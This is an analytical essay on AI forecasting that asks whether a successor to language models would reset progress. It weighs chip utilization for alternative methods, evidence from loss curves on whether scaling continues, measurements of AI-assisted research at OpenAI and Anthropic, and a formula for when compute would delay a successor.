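### Whether the chips would be ready

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander says that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a successor could skip this because "we've already scaled up". A laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough compute for a network the size of a human brain.

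The hardware exists. In September, Colossus 2 was first on Epoch AI's list of the largest data centers, with 946 megawatts for computing equipment. A Blackwell chip and its share of the rack draw about 1.8 kilowatts, so that is enough for roughly 500,000 chips, five times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

But a method may not reach 40%. The time a run takes is

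time = FLOP / (chips × peak speed × utilization)

where utilization is the share of the peak that the method achieves. The table gives the result for 100,000 Blackwell chips.

| Fresh compute (FLOP) | 40% utilization | 4% | 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10^26 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10^27 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |

A transformer-based JEPA belongs in the 40% column if its developers can load video fast enough, because its training consists mainly of the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. HRM's loop isn't a major obstacle either. Each puzzle's steps must run in order, but the chip can work on many puzzles at once.

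Sutton's agent fits current chips much worse, because it updates all its weights after every moment. A billion weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. For one update, the chip has to read them to make a prediction, read them again to work out the corrections, and write the new values back. Moving those 6 gigabytes takes an H100 about 1.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 6 microseconds, so utilization is around 0.3%. A language model avoids this because the chip applies each weight to thousands of tokens every time it reads it. The low utilization wouldn't slow down one agent running in real time, since ten updates a second would keep the chip busy for only 18 milliseconds of that second. It would be a problem if a developer wanted to run the agent through years of simulated life in a week.

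Spiking networks lose their main advantage on GPUs, which perform most of the calculations even when a signal is zero. Program search without a neural network suits GPUs least, because its candidate programs all branch differently.

How well each proposal runs on GPUs may also decide which one is adopted. The transformer replaced networks that read text one word at a time, partly because it could process all the words in a training text at once, which kept GPUs busy. Laboratories with hundreds of thousands of GPUs will probably prefer a successor that uses them well to one that is better in theory but leaves them idle.

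#### Getting a new method to run at scale

Chips also explain only part of the five years before ChatGPT. Alexander's own list includes training on human ratings as a separate landmark, in 2022. A new kind of system would need its own way of becoming useful to people, since even a JEPA that predicted the next embedding perfectly would not follow instructions.

Patel and Han point to another delay. They think research on models mattered more for making larger amounts of compute usable than for saving it. As networks and clusters grew, corrections to the weights exploded or vanished, memory ran out, and training became too slow. Researchers spent years removing these problems one at a time, and a successor may have different ones. Sapient's version of HRM-Text with a single shared network, for example, has already proved unstable at only 1 billion parameters.

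Scale also makes new methods harder to test. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought describes methods whose benefit grows with training compute. His example is mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a network for each token. In his hypothetical figures, it might save 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 75% at 10^25. A laboratory that tested such a method only in small runs could easily reject it. If a method's benefit instead shrank as compute grew, good results in small runs could lead the laboratory to waste a large run on it.

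These are reasons to expect the scale-up to take longer than the weeks in the table. They are weaker reasons to expect it to take another five years, because the data centers, the training software and many staff who can debug big runs are already in place.

### Would laboratories switch while scaling still pays?

Alexander expects no frontier laboratory to risk a new approach as long as larger language models keep getting better. If the models stopped improving, he predicts that there would be a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried proposals they already had, and that progress would then resume.

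The best public evidence on whether scaling still improves models is a record that OpenAI published in November 2026. It covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. OpenAI calls its measure log-perplexity, which is the ordinary loss averaged over all the tokens, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

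The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain reported for METR comes from fitting two straight lines to this record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take a little over five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

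That rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this reading, the faster rate reflects a backlog of progress arriving at once, and the underlying pace changed much less. Spreading the whole drop since GPT-4 evenly over about three and a half years gives 0.043 a year, twice METR's earlier rate and a bit more than a quarter of the later one. At that rate, the next milestone would be about 20 months away.

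The data could also be misleading. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The post also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that the test sample was small. However, a change in how text was split between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would not explain a bend in the curve in 2026. A curve that Kaplan published in December shows that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

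Larger and better-trained language models still bring returns, so laboratories have little commercial reason to abandon them. This supports Alexander's account of how laboratories behave, but it also shows a weakness in his argument. Loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, could keep falling for years while language models remained unable to build up knowledge over decades, as Byrnes expects, or to run a company alone. Laboratories would then keep scaling an approach that couldn't reach the target, without ever hitting the wall that is supposed to make them look elsewhere.

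This is less likely to hold up a successor for long, for two reasons. First, Alexander overstates the risk of trying one. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips running at 40% of peak performs about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so it could complete a training run larger than GPT-4's in 1% of that time. A frontier laboratory could test several new approaches at that scale without its customers noticing. Second, new companies are pursuing the alternatives regardless of what the large laboratories do, and AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence can each pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

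### Starting where language models stop

Only Alexander's forecast, that a successor would continue from the same level and "at the same rate", would justify extrapolating from language models regardless of what replaces them. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the closest recent test of that forecast.

Mowshowitz reads the loss record as showing that OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. This looks much like the pattern Alexander describes, in which one source of improvement slows and a laboratory finds another among existing ideas.

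The rate did change, though. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration, possibly because the test allows a model only five attempts at writing code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist recently split one of these trends by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, and found that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. A change of method that worked thus took about a year longer to speed up progress at a second leading laboratory.

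Reasoning models started with the abilities of language models because developers built them from language models. Their development is good evidence for Alexander's argument if the successor also reuses a language model's weights, but it is little evidence about a network trained from random weights, which has to learn everything a language model has already learned.

In that case, part of his claim might still hold for a different reason. Customers and laboratories will adopt a new system only when it beats the old one at something they care about, so to outsiders any successor will seem to start at or above the level of language models. Its performance could still improve with compute at a very different rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose language models score 50 on some test at 10^25 FLOP and gain 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while a rival scores 20 and gains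 25 points. At 10^26 the rival still trails by 45 to 60. At 10^27 both score 70, and at 10^28 the rival leads by 95 to 80. Extrapolating the language models' trend would give the right score at the crossover, but at 10^28 it would be 15 points below the rival's score.

Byrnes would go further, since he regards the present relationship between compute and performance as irrelevant to a new learning algorithm. He is right that the relationship need not be the same for a new algorithm. Extrapolating from language models is a reasonable default if the successor is built on them, but otherwise it is close to a guess.

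### Language models as the inventors

Language models could do the research that leads to a successor, even if the successor uses none of their weights or data. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of how much research their models do.

OpenAI reported in November that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

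Outsiders have only partly been able to check such claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

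#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's assessment concluded that Anthropic's research had accelerated and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Karthik Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because a company with more productive researchers also has a reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model of Ryan Greenblatt's:

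software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI quadruples the labor while compute stays the same, progress goes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress goes four times as fast, but only part of that speedup is due to AI.

Nostalgebraist suspects that AI assistance explains even less. If Anthropic sped up in late 2025 simply because it switched to reasoning models a year after OpenAI did, coding agents may account for little of the speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that added labor has roughly doubled the pace. He takes this as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments cancels the benefit, though he thinks such a shortage could still appear later.

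The doubling probably doesn't apply equally to the search for a successor. If it did, Alexander's 25% chance within three years would become a 25% chance within 18 months. The tasks in OpenAI's figures take a few hours and have a result that somebody can check, which suits improvements to an existing system. Patel and Han relay Greenblatt's observation that many past gains in training data are of this kind, since an automated researcher could train small models on different data and see which did best. Using language models for research would then improve them faster than it helped anyone replace them, and a successor would have to beat models that kept getting better.

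#### Tools or researchers

Byrnes expects language models to help find the next approach, but only as other research tools do, such as the PyTorch software library or Google's search engine. He wouldn't much care if they found it by themselves, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

The comparison of language models with PyTorch was easier to defend in 2025. Language models have since done things that a software library doesn't do, such as completing half of the jobs people give them and proving a conjecture that had been open since 1991. But nobody has reported a language model inventing a new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes means. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. Those advances would improve pretraining rather than replace it,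 so they might still leave Byrnes's question open.

Whether people or language models discover the new approach matters to forecasters, even if it doesn't matter to Byrnes. Suppose a language model trained with 10^27 FLOP finds an algorithm that needs only 10^22. That would be a reset in the strict sense, but its date would depend on when someone trained a model good enough to find the algorithm. Forecasters could then use curves of compute against capability for language models to predict when the successor would arrive, but not how much compute it would need.

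### When a reset would cause a delay

The search for a new method and the growth of affordable compute go on at the same time. A forecaster shouldn't add the two waits together, because only the longer one counts:

time to a successor = max(search time, log(R / C) / log(g)) + time to make it work at scale

Suppose the largest training run anyone can afford today, C, is 10^27 FLOP. After a three-year search for a successor, the largest affordable run would be about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP if the yearly growth, g, is fivefold, or 1.6 × 10^28 if it is 2.5-fold. If the compute the successor needs, R, is less than that, training could begin on the day somebody found it. The longer the search takes, the less likely compute is to delay the successor.

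A reset would therefore cause a delay in a few cases. One is an approach that needs far more compute than language models use. Even if Silver found the right method tomorrow, the wait for a superlearner that needed 10^32 FLOP would be seven years if compute grew fivefold a year, or almost 13 if it grew 2.5-fold. Another is a design that runs badly on GPUs. C would then include only suitable chips, and hardly any exist for spiking networks. Companies would have to design them, build them in volume and write the software, while GPUs for language models kept improving.

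Experience can also be the obstacle, since more chips can't speed up a robot's life in the real world or a clinical trial.

Even these delays would postpone advanced AI only if language models couldn't reach the same level first. If they couldn't, the length of the delay would depend mostly on the search, the only term in the formula that nobody can estimate from chip sales.
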